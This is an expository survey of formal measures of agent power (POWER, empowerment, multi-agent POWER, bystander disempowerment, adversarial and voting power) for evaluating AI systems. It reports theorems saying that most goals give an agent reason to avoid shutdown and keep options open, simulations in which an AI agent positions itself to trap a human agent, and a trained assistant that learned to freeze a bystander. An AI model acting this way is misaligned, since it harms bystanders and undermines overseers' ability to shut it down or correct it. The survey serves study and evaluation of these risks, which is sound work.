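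In the first setting, seven on/off switches respond, but the person cannot reach any of the goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second setting, the switches do nothing, but the person can reach any one of the goals at any of the three steps. Including the history in which the person reaches none, there are 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that chose the setting with higher empowerment would choose the first, where the person can flip switches but cannot reach any goal.

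Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score based on Heitzig and Potham's measure of how reliably a person could attain each goal. The average correlation between the rankings was only moderate, at 0.58 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation), even though the researchers counted every outcome as a possible goal, so there were no useless switches.

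### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

POWER and empowerment rank choices among different numbers of permanent rooms in the same order, but they rank some other positions differently. The table uses a discount rate of 0.9. Its empowerment values are based on the whole sequence of states, not just the last one, as in the work of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues.

| Position | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
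|---|---|---|
| Dead end, uniform reward | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fork with two permanent rooms | 0.67 | 1 |
| Dead end whose reward is always 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Eight rooms for one step, then a shared dead end | 0.54 | 3 |

The pleasant dead end has more POWER than the fork but less empowerment. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, criticises POWER for mixing control with luck, since a state that gives an agent a lot of reward has high POWER even if the agent can't control anything. In the dead-end example, the luck comes from a distribution that favours one state.

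The two measures can also disagree when every state's reward comes from the same uniform distribution, as the eight rooms show. The agent chooses one of eight rooms, spends one step there and then enters the same dead end whichever room it chose. The best of the eight rooms has an average reward of 8/9, but that step has a weight of only 0.1. The dead end has an average reward of 1/2 and a weight of 0.9, so POWER is 0.54. Empowerment is 3 bits because there are eight possible histories. The fork has lower empowerment because it has only two possible histories, but higher POWER because the choice between them is permanent.

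POWER depends on how long the effects of a choice last, whereas empowerment is the same whether they are brief or permanent. An evaluator worried about an agent seizing control of a resource therefore has reason to prefer POWER. However, if the discount rate is below about 0.57, the next step matters so much that the eight rooms have more POWER than the fork.

The original version of empowerment, which depends only on the last state, does no better. For the eight rooms, it is 3 bits with a horizon of one step and 0 with a horizon of two. Turner and colleagues object to this dependence on the horizon and give an example in which the value keeps changing as the horizon alternates between odd and even.

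### Comparing positions without averaging over goals

POWER and empowerment each use one number to summarize everything an agent could do. An evaluator can also compare two positions directly. The first position gives at least as much power as the second if an agent can attain from the first everything it could attain from the second.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this precise for decision trees, which branch at choices and at chance events and finish in final outcomes. Each strategy leads to a lottery, meaning a probability for every final outcome. If $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is the set of lotteries that an agent can choose from at the start of tree $t$, then $t_1$ gives at least as much power as $t_2$ when

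$$\mathcal{L}(t_2) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(t_1)$$

Oberman uses a similar definition for processes that go on indefinitely. Each policy determines how much discounted time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The feasible set $\mathcal{F}(x)$ contains every such pattern that the agent could produce from state $x$. State $x$ is at least as powerful as $x'$ if $\mathcal{F}(x)$ contains $\mathcal{F}(x')$. Equivalently, the agent could do at least as well from $x$ as from $x'$ for every possible goal. The two conditions are equivalent because more options never lower the best attainable value, and if the agent could produce some pattern only from $x'$, then for some goal that pattern is better than everything attainable from $x$.

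Taken literally, Oberman's definition never ranks one state above another, because the patterns include the current step and an agent whose only goal is to be in $x'$ is always better off already being there. The evaluator can fix this by leaving out the current step, as POWER does.

The ordering works well when one position adds options to another. In system B, agent 1 can choose the equal split it gets in system A or take everything, so it has more power in B whatever one assumes about its goals. Tarsney argues that gaining free information never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Similarly, an agent usually has more power if it survives than if it is destroyed, because a surviving agent could do nothing, with much the same result as if it were gone.

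But most pairs of positions are unranked. A fork leading to rooms $a$ and $b$ ranks above a dead end in room $a$, but not above a dead end in room $c$, because an agent that wants to be in $c$ is better off there. Oberman's example is a wealthy person who is housebound and a poor person who can travel, each of whom can do things the other can't. Tarsney expects the ordering to rank few real choices, since nearly every action means giving something up.

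Ranking these pairs by a number requires an added assumption. Oberman calls such a number a scalarization if it never falls when the feasible set grows, and counts both POWER and empowerment as examples. Scalarizations can't contradict the ordering, so two of them can rank a pair of positions in opposite ways only if the ordering leaves that pair unranked. Both disagreements in the table involve unranked pairs, because the fork doesn't lead to the pleasant dead end or to any of the eight rooms, and none of those positions leads to the fork's two rooms.

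One modest assumption is that it doesn't matter which outcomes an agent controls. Tarsney considers orderings in which the evaluator may relabel the outcomes before comparing the sets. The fork then ranks above every dead end. But some positions remain unranked, as in the following example from Tarsney with four possible outcomes.

In the first position, the agent can veto one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can boost one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, for which three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, wants the veto to avoid the bad outcome. An agent that is hard to please, for which only one outcome is worth 1, wants the boost.

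| Measure | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| POWER, easy-to-please goals | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| POWER, hard-to-please goals | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.42 | 0.21 |

With uniform rewards, the two positions have the same POWER, and a small shift toward either kind of goal would break the tie. Empowerment's formula contains no goals, but its ranking still isn't neutral between them. Empowerment is twice as high for the veto, which also has more POWER when goals are easy to please.

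Tarsney also considers a measure that seems more even-handed. It takes the highest probability that the agent could give each possible set of outcomes, then averages these probabilities. This too results in a tie, at 0.65. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can reliably match what agents with unknown goals would choose. The proof assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no kind of goal is ruled out, and that the agents are not indifferent to everything.

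### The objection that the goals do the work

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. They therefore consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. For example, if the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to the two rooms at a fork and a separate dead end, the highest reward is at the fork in four of the six possible assignments. More generally, suppose one position's options include a relabelled copy of another's. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of bounded rewards, the first position has at least as much POWER as the second under at least half of the reassignments. They use similar reasoning to argue that most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open and avoid shutdown.

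Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that such a vote among reassigned goals reveals little about any actual agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even if most reassignments of those values would lead it to do something else. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) also points out that designers don't choose goals at random, so to predict what an agent will do, we need to know which goals they are likely to give it. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but note that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

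Thorstad also questions the counting of states, using an example in which a large network called Dreamland replaces the shutdown state. An agent can never leave Dreamland and can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the agent can move freely among them, Dreamland's POWER with independent uniform rewards is 0.99, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary shutdown state. Its empowerment over a single step is 6.6 bits. By the logic of Turner and colleagues' theorem, an agent would prefer to enter Dreamland under most goals. If a sensible agent would treat all 100 states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

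Dreamland also shows that evaluators can raise an agent's measured power just by describing the same situation in more detail. They could avoid this by giving all the sheep-counting states the same reward, which brings POWER back to 0.5. But then they have to decide which differences between states matter, the kind of judgement that a neutral distribution was supposed to make unnecessary.

The rest of Thorstad's objection is less serious for an evaluator, because it concerns predictions about what agents will do, which POWER doesn't reliably provide anyway. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one position has a POWER of 3/4 and another 2/3, but moving to the second is optimal with a probability of 2/3, because going through the first is usually a detour. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent could do can use the distribution to state which abilities matter, rather than to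 guess the agent's goals. The regulator of an electricity grid, for example, could give extra weight to goals that involve cutting off the supply. The choice of distribution still affects the result, so the regulator should state it and check whether other reasonable distributions would reverse the ranking.

To measure a particular person's power, Oberman suggests using that person's own goals instead of a distribution over goals. The measure is then how well the person could still achieve those goals. This makes sense for a patient who needs an appointment, but less sense for a software agent whose goals might change or might not be what its designers intended.

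The choice of distribution also matters less when one agent can control almost everything. Tarsney points out that an agent able to bring about any outcome with certainty is in at least as good a position as any other agent, whatever its goals. An agent that can almost do this will be near the top of the ranking for every goal. The ranking is most likely to depend on the evaluator's assumptions when several agents each control something different.

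## Measuring power relative to other agents

Two delivery robots have to cross a river. Each can take a narrow bridge or a longer road. A robot that has the bridge to itself earns 10, but if both drive onto it, they get stuck and earn nothing. A robot that takes the road always earns 4. In the table, robot 1's reward comes first.

| | Robot 2 takes the bridge | Robot 2 takes the road |
|---|---|---|
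| Robot 1 takes the bridge | 0, 0 | 10, 4 |
| Robot 1 takes the road | 4, 10 | 4, 4 |

Robot 1 can earn at most 10 if robot 2 takes the road, but only 4 if robot 2 takes the bridge. To measure robot 1's power, an evaluator therefore has to assume something about how robot 2 acts. The evaluator can hold robot 2's policy fixed, let robot 2 respond to what robot 1 does, or assume that robot 2 minimizes what robot 1 can earn.

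### Fixed, responsive or hostile

Holding the policy fixed is the simplest choice and describes the system as it runs today. If robot 2 always takes the road, robot 1 could earn 10. But this figure becomes outdated if robot 2 learns that the bridge is often free and starts using it.

Letting robot 2 respond is more realistic when agents keep learning. The evaluator then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. This game has three. Robot 1 can take the bridge and robot 2 the road, they can do the reverse, or each can take the bridge with 60% probability. Robot 1 earns 10 in the first equilibrium and an average of 4 in the other two. The rewards don't determine which equilibrium the robots will reach, so the evaluator has no single figure to report. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by having an AI system predict each person's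 behaviour before choosing its own policy.

In the worst case, robot 1 can still guarantee itself 4 by taking the road. Oberman uses this kind of guarantee to define the power of a person who takes advice from an AI system:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

Here $u$ is the person's goal, $x$ is the current state and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the time the person does what the advisor recommends. The rest of the time, the person follows their own policy, $\pi$. The formula gives the value of the best $\pi$ when the advisor's policy, $\sigma$, is as damaging as possible. Suppose someone would, left alone, do a task worth 1 every day. If they follow advice on 30% of days, a hostile advisor could divert them to something worthless on those days, so they can guarantee an average of only 0.7 a day.

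The guarantee is still 0.7 if the advisor is helpful. This fits the republican view that a person with a kind master still has a master, and Oberman accounts for the advisor's helpfulness separately. Worst-case power is a sensible measure when an evaluator worries about sabotage. It is less useful for describing ordinary life, because hardly anyone could guarantee a safe drive home if every other driver were trying to hit them.

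The same choice comes up when an evaluator measures one agent's power over another. De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, lets the other agents respond. The power of agent $i$ over agent $j$ is the change in $j$'s equilibrium reward when $i$ switches from trying to harm $j$ to trying to help, as a share of the change if everyone switched:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{E_j(i \text{ helps } j) - E_j(i \text{ harms } j)}{E_j(\text{all help } j) - E_j(\text{all harm } j)}$$

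In the numerator, every agent except $i$ pursues its own reward. If there are several equilibria, De Luca excludes any equilibrium if another would make one agent better off and none worse off, then averages over the rest.

If robot 1 wants to help robot 2, it leaves the bridge free and robot 2 earns 10. If it wants to harm robot 2, it threatens to block the bridge, so robot 2 takes the road and earns 4. Robot 2 would earn 10 if both robots acted to help it and 0 if both acted to harm it. Robot 1's power over robot 2 is therefore (10 − 4)/(10 − 0) = 0.6. If robot 2 always drove onto the bridge, robot 1 could move its reward from 0 to 10 and the ratio would be 1, so robot 2's ability to respond reduces robot 1's power over it by 40%.

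### POWER in games

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extends POWER by holding the other players' strategies fixed. Turner had first considered defining power as the ability to get one's way against everybody else's best efforts, but decided this wasn't quite right.

In their games, each player $i$ first receives a goal $t_i$ at random, and then all the players choose an action at once. A strategy assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each goal the player might have. Let $\sigma$ be the list of everyone's strategies and $\sigma_{-i}$ the same list without player $i$. Then

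$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

where $f_i$ is the reward that player $i$ can expect from action $a_i$ if the others follow their strategies. As in the version for a single agent, POWER is the best attainable result, averaged over goals.

Stavrianos and Turner prove that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, $c$, the players' POWERs add up to at least $c$, and to exactly $c$ only in a Nash equilibrium. Each player's best action is at least as good as what the player actually does, so each player's POWER is at least as high as its expected reward, and the expected rewards add up to $c$. The two totals are equal only if no player could do better by acting differently, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

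In one example game, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 if the coins match, and player 2 earns 1 if they differ, so the rewards always add up to 1. Each player has only one possible goal, so there is no need to average over goals.

| Strategies | POWER of player 1 | POWER of player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 shows heads 70% of the time, player 2 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
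| Both show heads 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, player 2 loses every round but could win every round by switching to tails. The third row is the only equilibrium. When player 1 goes from showing heads 70% of the time to 50%, its own POWER doesn't change, but player 2 can no longer exploit a predictable opponent. As players get better, one player's gain in POWER increasingly comes at another's expense, a general tendency that Stavrianos and Turner call power-scarcity.

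In the comments on the post, a reader, adamShimi, objected that the result was obvious, because if someone plays better in a game where not everyone can win, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner agreed that the conclusion was intuitive but thought it worth proving with a notion of power that matched the one in the earlier single-agent theorems. Turner had expected the total to be constant whatever the players did, and at first didn't believe the theorem. After rereading the post, adamShimi suggested that Turner's first intuition had treated POWER as a player's chance of winning, when it is how well the player could do if nobody else changed what they were doing. The post explains this, but adamShimi had missed it on a first reading, and became somewhat more positive after seeing it.

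Evaluators could easily share this misunderstanding, even though the theorem may be easy to prove. Each player's POWER is what it could get if it alone changed its behaviour, not its share of a fixed total. The players usually cannot all get these amounts together. Another reader found it odd that total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly, and suggested reporting each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought the higher total reflected real mistakes that players could exploit. Dividing by the total would remove this information, which an evaluator looking for weaknesses would want to keep. For example, each player's share is one half in both the first and third rows of the table, although the players are completely exploitable in one and not at all in the other.

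Another of adamShimi's criticisms, which is harder to answer, is that an evaluator has to know the other players' strategies to use the definition, and working these out can be difficult. The definition also leaves out the advantage of committing first. Turner mentions the game of chicken, where a driver who tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Similarly, if robot 1 could prove that it was going to take the bridge, robot 2 would do best to take the road. But if robot 2 currently always takes the bridge, robot 1's POWER is only 4.

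Turner has since added a warning to a copy of the post, saying that treating reward functions as goals misunderstands how AI training works. Like Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorems, this warning matters more for predicting what a trained system will do than for measuring what it could do.

The theorem covers only constant-sum games, in which two players always have exactly opposite interests. If both players in the coin game wanted the coins to match, both could always show heads. This would be an equilibrium in which each had a POWER of 1, so POWER would not be scarce. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), treats opposite and identical interests as the two ends of a scale. It proposes ways to measure a game's position on that scale but does not establish how POWER depends on it.

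### A human and an AI on a grid

Most agents' goals are neither identical nor opposite. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) studied agents with unrelated goals. In its simulations, two agents move around a grid. Agent H represents a human and agent A represents a powerful AI.

The researchers assumed that such an AI would learn so much faster than a human that the human would seem to stand still. They therefore trained the agents one after the other. First they drew a random goal for each agent. H learned the best policy for its goal while A moved at random. The researchers then froze H's policy, and A learned the best reply to it for A's own goal. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and averaged the results. H's POWER in state $s$ is

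$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi_H}_{R_H}(s \mid \gamma, \pi_A) - R_H(s)\right]$$

where $R_H$ is H's goal, $\pi_H$ is the frozen policy and $\pi_A$ is A's reply to it. A's POWER has the same form with the agents' roles exchanged.

The formulas look alike but measure different things. A's policy is the best one against H, so A's POWER is what A could achieve. H's policy was the best one when A moved at random, and H never gets to adjust it, so H's POWER is only what H would achieve by keeping that policy. Training in this order avoids the problem of multiple equilibria, but it also means that some of H's measured weakness comes from following an outdated policy that a real person might change.

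Harris and Suo then measured the correlation between the two agents' POWERs across all possible positions. A positive correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be good for the other. On a three-by-three grid, the correlation was 1 when the agents had identical goals and about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated. Harris and Suo call the second result instrumental misalignment-by-default, because the agents valued conflicting positions although their goals did not conflict. When they blended identical and unrelated goals, the correlation between the POWERs rose to zero only when the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2, although this threshold depends on the blending method.

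They also tried a maze with 31 cells, again with unrelated goals. In some runs, the agents could share a cell and pass through each other. In others, they could not, so one could block the other's way.

| Correlation between the agents' POWERs | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (discount rate 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (discount rate 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

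All four correlations are negative, but blocking had opposite effects on the two kinds of agent. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other because they blocked each other. This gave them a shared reason to keep apart and made the correlation less negative. A dead end in one corner of the maze sharpened the conflict between far-sighted agents. A's POWER was highest when it was close enough to trap H there, and H's POWER was low in those positions. Signs of trapping appeared quite suddenly once the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

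The correlations don't measure how much POWER H lost, which could be very little. In one comparison with short-sighted agents that could share a cell, H's POWER was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction, where A had more options. A's POWER, by contrast, was nearly the same wherever H stood.

Agents that could pass through each other still conflicted because Harris and Suo drew a separate random reward for every pair of positions. Whenever A moved, the rewards that H could get from each cell changed completely. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, agents that could share a cell would have had no effect on each other, and the correlation in the left-hand column would have been exactly zero. Real agents often affect what others can gain from a position, but we can't learn how often from these experiments, because Harris and Suo built this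 dependence into the rewards.

Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They presented only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They note that real rewards are usually sparser than theirs. They also note that the results seemed to depend fairly strongly on how A behaved while H was learning. In early tests, H tended to be more vulnerable if A had followed a predictable policy during that time instead of a random one.

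### Bystander disempowerment

In Harris and Suo's experiments, the AI pursued a goal of its own. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) instead considers an AI assistant that is trying to help someone. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for its user, a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else (the bystanders) to arrange their work.

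Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's influence with a variant of empowerment. It is the information that the bystander's actions do carry about the state a few steps later, not the most that they could carry. If $E_B(S_t;\pi_A)$ is this amount at step $t$ when the assistant follows policy $\pi_A$, the total over an episode is

$$J_B(\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t E_B(S_t;\pi_A)\right]$$

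Bystander disempowerment is the fall in this total compared with a reference policy, $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$, that the assistant might have followed instead:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero.

Suppose a bystander in a corridor tries to go left, go right or stay put, each a third of the time. If the way is clear, the three actions lead to three different places and the bystander has $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of empowerment. If a box blocks the left side, trying to go left has the same result as staying put, and empowerment falls to 0.92 bits. It is 0 if the bystander cannot move at all. So if an assistant leaves a box on the left where the reference assistant would have kept the way clear, the bystander loses 0.67 bits of empowerment per step.

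One could instead count the places the bystander might still end up in. Yang and colleagues prefer empowerment because the bystander may be able to get to a place only because of someone else's actions. If the assistant carried the bystander from room to room on its own schedule, the bystander would still visit every room but could not choose when.

They also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Call an action a tradeoff if, compared with the reference policy, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be the number of extra times in an episode that the assistant chooses such actions, with later steps counting less. Finally, let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

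$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}$$

For instance, if an assistant makes ten extra tradeoffs and the bystander loses at least half a bit from each, the bystander ends up worse off unless the assistant's other behaviour gives it at least 5 bits. This condition does little more than require that the losses exceed the gains. An evaluator couldn't use it to predict disempowerment from a map of the environment, because $\eta$ depends on what the assistant has learned to do. But an evaluator could use it to decide what to look for, such as an assistant that repeatedly closes a passage that the bystander needs.

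Yang and colleagues built a set of test worlds called Disempower-Grid to find out how often disempowerment happens. Each is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander take the shortest path to their own goals, and whenever one of them arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal, and others to help the user reach that goal, an objective called goal inference. In these runs they used the bystander's empowerment only to evaluate the assistants, although they also tried adding it to the objective.

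They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four capability levels. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with standard errors.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
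| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

The two objectives gave similar results for the assistants that had a body. The differences are not statistically significant in the first two rows but are highly significant in the last two. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the differences must come from what the assistants learned to do.

The most striking figure, 96%, comes from the assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps at any time. With goal inference, it learned to do this whenever the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements were noise that made it harder to get the user to the goal, and that freezing removed it.

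The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone, plausibly because its reward was calculated as if the bystander always moved at random, whatever the real bystander did. Even so, we should not be confident that empowerment is a safe objective, because it gave no weight to the bystander's freedom. If the calculation had predicted the bystander's movements more realistically, freezing the bystander might have become worthwhile.

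More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Letting the assistant pull boxes as well as push them raised the rate of harm to the bystander under both objectives, though not significantly. Letting it move any box from anywhere then cut the rate from 56% to 31% when it maximised the user's empowerment, but hardly changed the rate when it used goal inference. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to harm the bystander by accident.

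The layouts with the most disempowerment also suggest a simpler reason, which is that an assistant without a body can't block the bystander's way. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it.

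### The choice of reference policy

In one of the layouts where the assistant had no body, the bystander started in a corner with a box blocking the way out. The assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission, but only because their reference policy chooses every action at random and would eventually have moved the box. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, this one took nothing away from the bystander.

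A random reference can also hide harm. If the assistant can freeze the bystander, a random policy will presumably do so fairly often, so an assistant that never does starts with an advantage in the comparison. In the corridor example, suppose a random assistant leaves the bystander free to move in all directions half the time and unable to move the other half.

| Bystander's empowerment, bits per step | Trained assistant | Idle assistant | Random assistant | Loss compared with idle | Loss compared with random |
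|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained assistant leaves the bystander trapped | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Trained assistant blocks the left side | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.13 |

The two references lead to opposite conclusions in both cases. This makes it hard to compare the four levels of capability, because a random assistant with more abilities also affects the bystander differently. For example, the 27% rate for the assistant that could freeze the bystander may be low partly because the random assistant treated the bystander so badly.

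The right reference policy depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who wants to know what changed when someone switched the assistant on should compare it with an idle one. To judge whether the assistant could have helped the user with less harm to others, the evaluator needs a reference that also helps the user, such as the best policy that leaves the bystander's empowerment intact. A random policy is a poor reference for both questions, but anyone can reproduce it. Ideally, an evaluator would report results for at least two references and point out where the results differ.

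Even the case without an assistant can be a problematic baseline. Oberman compares what people can do with an AI advisor to what they could do without one, and acknowledges that the model treats their unaided skill as constant. But someone who has followed a navigation app for years may no longer be able to find the way alone, so the model would overestimate what that person can still guarantee by ignoring the advice.

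The rates in Disempower-Grid also depend on the definition of disempowerment, which includes any fall in empowerment, however small. If an assistant had no systematic effect and the measured differences were only noise, about half of the layouts would count as disempowering. A rate near 50% is therefore weak evidence of harm on its own, but 96% is strong evidence relative to the random reference. The layouts are also not typical of shared spaces, because the program that generated them placed boxes around the user's starting position. The percentages show that disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it, but they do not measure how common it would be in an office or a hospital.

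The calculation also leaves out how the assistant responds. To estimate empowerment in a given state, it tries each of the bystander's possible actions once, then simulates the rest of the three steps with everyone, including the assistant, moving at random. The assistant's trained policy therefore affects the result only through the states it leads to. A box that permanently blocks a corridor shows up clearly, but an assistant that waits beside an open corridor and steps in only when the bystander approaches may hardly show up at all.

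The bystander doesn't respond either. It keeps taking the shortest path to its goal, even after the assistant has blocked it many times. A person would look for another route, complain to the user or get an assistant of their own, and any of these could reduce the harm. But adapting could also make the harm harder to detect. If the bystander gives up on the crowded half of the grid, where its goals are, and stays in the empty half, it can move freely again. Its measured empowerment may then return to normal even though it no longer reaches its goals. An evaluator can check for this by measuring empowerment before and after the bystander has had time to adapt, and by recording how often it still reaches its goals.

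## Measuring how control is divided within a group

Yang and colleagues' test worlds have one assistant and one bystander. In a larger group, any agent might be able to harm any other, so an evaluator needs a figure for every pair of agents and a way to interpret them together.

### One-step adversarial power

Li and Dennis define the power of agent $j$ over agent $i$ as the amount that $i$ would lose if $j$ did its worst to $i$ for a single step and then returned to its usual policy. They call this one-step adversarial power:

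$$\text{power}(i,j \mid s,\pi) = \Big(r_i + \mathbb{E}[U_i(s')]\Big) - \min_{a_j}\Big(r_i^{a_j} + \mathbb{E}[U_i(s'_{a_j})]\Big)$$

The first bracket is $i$'s expected return from state $s$ if every agent follows its policy in $\pi$. It is the sum of the reward $r_i$ at this step and the expected return $U_i$ from the next state, $s'$. The second bracket is the same sum if $j$ takes action $a_j$ instead, and the minimum is reached at the action that is worst for $i$.

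Because of the subtraction, an agent has power only if its choice makes a difference. In one of Li and Dennis's examples, player 2 loses 8, 9 or 10 depending on its own choice, whatever player 1 does. Player 1's actions are all equally bad for player 2, so player 1 has no power over player 2.

The table below gives the loss that each agent could cause in one day in the gate example, where three agents each receive 4 units a day. Nobody can close the gate in system A, and agent 1 controls it in system B.

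| Acting agent | A: loss to agent 1 | A: loss to agent 2 | A: loss to agent 3 | B: loss to agent 1 | B: loss to agent 2 | B: loss to agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – |

The entries for agent 1 in system B are only 4 because agent 1 goes back to sharing the next day. If it could jam the gate shut for good, one action on the first of 30 days would deprive agent 2 of all 120 units, and the entry would be 120. The measure therefore counts irreversible harm in full but misses harm that builds up over many reversible steps. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work.

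The subtraction also means that agent 1's measured power over agent 2 is zero if its usual policy is to keep everything, because it cannot treat agent 2 any worse. A zero can therefore mean that the agent is harmless or that it is already doing all the harm it can, so an evaluator should check the returns as well. If agent 1 can only share equally or keep everything, comparing its worst action with its best one, instead of its usual one, gives 4 whichever it usually does.

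### From a table to one number

When a system has more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power that the others have over each agent. This average is 2 for agent 2 in system B. They used it in their experiments but leave open which summary is best. An evaluator who wants one number for the whole group could take the mean of all the entries, the largest entry or a concentration index.

The best-known concentration index is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Here, it is the sum of the agents' squared shares, where an agent's share is the total of its row divided by the total of the whole table. The index is 1 if one agent has all the power and $1/N$ if $N$ agents have equal amounts.

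| System | Mean | Largest entry | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nobody can close the gate | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| B: agent 1 can cut off both others | 1.33 | 4 | 1 |
| Each agent can cut off one other, in a ring | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Each agent can cut off both others | 4 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Agent 1 can withhold 0.1 from both others | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1 |

The mean can be low even when there is a lone gatekeeper, especially in a large group. If one agent out of 100 can cut off all the rest, the mean is only 0.04. The largest entry reveals the gatekeeper, but it is the same for the three middle systems, so it doesn't show how many agents have such power or how many could suffer from it.

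The Herfindahl index ignores the amount of power, so it is 1 whenever agent 1 holds all the power, whether that agent can withhold everything or almost nothing. Spreading control widely also does not necessarily make a system safe. The index is low when each of three agents can cut off the other two, even though any one of them could then ruin the group.

Even the full table can be misleading, because each entry assumes the action that is worst for one particular victim. If agent 1 could withhold only one share a day, its row would still read 4 and 4, but it could do only 4 units of damage a day in total, not 8.

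### Voting power

In the gate with two locks, agents 1 and 2 can cut off agent 3 only by acting together, so a table of one-step power would contain only zeros. An evaluator therefore has to consider groups of agents as well.

Game theorists have long measured how control is divided among voters. In a weighted voting game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. A player is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) describes the two standard measures of a player's power. One of them, the Banzhaf index, is the number of coalitions to which a player is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all players.

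In an example that the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* calls famous, three players have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and it takes 51 to win. No player can win alone.

| Coalition | Votes | Result | Critical players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 99 | wins | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 51 | wins | 1 and 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 50 | loses | – |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100 | wins | 1 |

Player 1 is critical three times and the others once each, so the Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Player 2 has 49 times as many votes as player 3 but no more power, because either of them is enough to give player 1 a majority.

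The Shapley–Shubik index instead measures how often each player's arrival makes a coalition win when the players join one by one. Player 1 is decisive in four of the six possible orders and the others in one each, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The indices differ because Banzhaf treats all coalitions as equally likely, while Shapley–Shubik treats all orders as equally likely.

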